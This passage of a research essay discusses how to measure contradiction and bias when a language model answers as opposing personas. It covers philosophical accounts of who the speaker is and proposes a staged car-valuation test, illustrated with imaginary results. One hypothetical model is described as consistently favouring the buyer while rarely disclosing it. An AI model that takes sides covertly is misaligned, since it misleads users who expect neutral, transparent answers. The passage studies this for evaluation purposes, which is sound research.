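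Opposed personas also make bias hard to measure, because bias is measured from a correct answer and here there is none. An experimenter can instead measure from the midpoint between the two personas, without treating it as correct. The average squared distance from the midpoint equals the square of the average lean plus the variance. On Lee and colleagues' stance scale, where the midpoint is 0, this sum is 1 + 0 if every reply scores +1, and 0 + 1 if half score +1 and half score −1. The replies are equally far from the midpoint in both cases, but only the first case shows a consistent preference.

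### Whose contradiction is it?

Counting contradictions between answers assumes that they all come from the same speaker. Philosophers disagree about whether that speaker is the trained model, one conversation or one character.

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chat systems as having quasi-beliefs, a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. He argues that these quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation thread, not to the trained model, which behaves too differently from one conversation to another. The virtual entity persists even if the service switches to another model partway through the thread. On this view, opposite answers can contradict each other if they come from the same thread, but across two threads they are more like a disagreement between two people.

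*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) applies interpretationism, the prediction-based view of belief that also guided Smolin and Wilder, to a model within one conversation. It interprets the model as wanting to be helpful, honest and harmless while also pursuing any goals in the prompt. This interpretation easily predicts that a model asked for two personas will reply in two voices, so the reply would not count as incoherent. An unprompted contradiction about the number of doors would count against the interpretation, although one slip wouldn't matter much if the other predictions held.

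Beckmann and Butlin consider characters as well as conversations, and organise the evidence around three hypotheses:

- **Gateway features.** A single persona direction can switch a model between broad sets of responses. A trained model may then contain the reasoning behind two opposite answers, and getting both by changing the persona shows only that both are available.
- **Persona space.** A few such directions together specify a character, much as coordinates specify a place. If characters shade into one another, two answers can come from the same speaker to a greater or lesser degree, and so can a contradiction.
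- **Persona regions.** The space contains separate regions in which a model tends to settle and stay. Opposite answers from within one region would then be contradictions, while answers from different regions would come from different characters.

Beckmann and Butlin consider gateway features well supported. The evidence for a persona space comes from one study of three models. The evidence for separate regions within that space is partial. It is strongest for the default assistant, and there is some for a malicious persona and for one that claims to be conscious.

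If separate regions exist, a mind could be one persona within one conversation, or the mechanism that produces a persona in every conversation where the model adopts it. The table shows whether opposite answers would count as a contradiction under these two views and the two that tie a mind to a conversation.

| Who is speaking | Persona moves to another region mid-conversation | Service changes model mid-conversation | Same persona in two conversations |
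|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation thread | Yes | Yes | No |
| One model in one conversation | Yes | No | No |
| One persona in one conversation | No | No | No |
| One persona wherever the model adopts it | No | No | Yes |

The last "yes" needs a qualification. Two users might give the same persona conflicting news in separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin compare the persona to a person who holds different beliefs at different times because of different experiences. The comparison doesn't apply if both conversations contain the same information.

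The buyer and the seller probably don't have regions of their own. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish lasting personas from shallower roles. In their example, a model can play Darwin without having a Darwin persona. If the buyer and the seller are both roles of the default assistant, then on every view in the table, a two-voiced reply has a single speaker, which may still be an assistant doing what the prompt asked.

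Birch rejects all four views. As Keeling and Street (2026) explain, he regards the characters in chat systems as projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may contribute to one conversation. An experimenter who agreed with Birch could still find contradictions in the text but could not attribute them to a lasting speaker.

### A combined test

No study appears to have run both kinds of test on the same models. Lee and colleagues' persona experiment and Smolin and Wilder's study of beliefs both tested Gemma 3 12B, but they used different questions, so their results can't show whether models with steadier beliefs take sides less.

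A combined test could use an advert for a car that lists its year, colour and number of doors. In each run, the model values the car and answers a pair of factual questions, such as whether it has four doors and whether it has two. The experimenter does 100 runs at each of these stages:

1. The model answers under a neutral prompt.
2. It answers as the buyer alone.
3. It answers as the seller alone.
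4. It answers as both.
5. The experimenter asks directly whether the two personas conflict, and in separate runs asks the same about a compatible pair.
6. A neutral prompt replaces the double one in the same conversation, and the model values the car again.

Lee and colleagues' design already covers most of the first five stages. The main additions are the shared facts, the compatible pair and the return to neutral. The following results for three imaginary models show what these additions could reveal.

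| Measure | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: contradictory factual answers | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Neutral: average valuation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Buyer alone: average valuation | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Seller alone: average valuation | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Both: average valuation | $7,100 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Both: standard deviation of valuations | $100 | $1,000 | $100 |
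| Both: contradictory factual answers | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Both: mentions the conflict unprompted | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Asked directly: reports a conflict | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Asked about a compatible pair: reports a conflict | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| Neutral again: average valuation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $7,500 |

All three models would score 4% on an ordinary contradiction probe. Under the double prompt, however, P almost always favours the buyer and rarely discloses this. It identifies the conflict when asked, and it rarely reports one for the compatible pair, which suggests that it isn't just reporting problems out of habit.

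Q has the same average valuation as R, but it picks a side at random, valuing the car at $7,000 in half its runs and $9,000 in the other half. Two of its conversations will therefore give different valuations half the time. This is a contradiction if the speaker is the default assistant wherever it appears, because every run had the same prompt and advert, but not if each conversation is a separate speaker. Q's answer to the direct question means little, since it reports a conflict almost as often when there isn't one.

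R settles near the middle and usually tells the user about the conflict, so it would score best on a test of disclosure. But it contradicts itself about the advert five times as often as it did under the neutral prompt. Neither persona called for these contradictions, so they are the clearest sign of incoherence in the table. With 20 runs per stage, R would contradict itself about once under the neutral prompt and four times under the conflicting one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

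R also undervalues the car after the personas are dropped. The experimenter has to test this in the same conversation, because a fresh one would repeat the first stage. Beckmann and Butlin found one way a persona can carry over. They led Qwen 3 32B into a persona that claimed to be conscious, then edited the activations stored from its earlier replies. When asked "who are you?", the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited one called itself a language model in all ten. R's lower valuation could come from stored activations like these, or from text still visible in its earlier replies, such as the buyer's complaints about the car. Repeating the last stage with those complaints removed would help distinguish these two causes.
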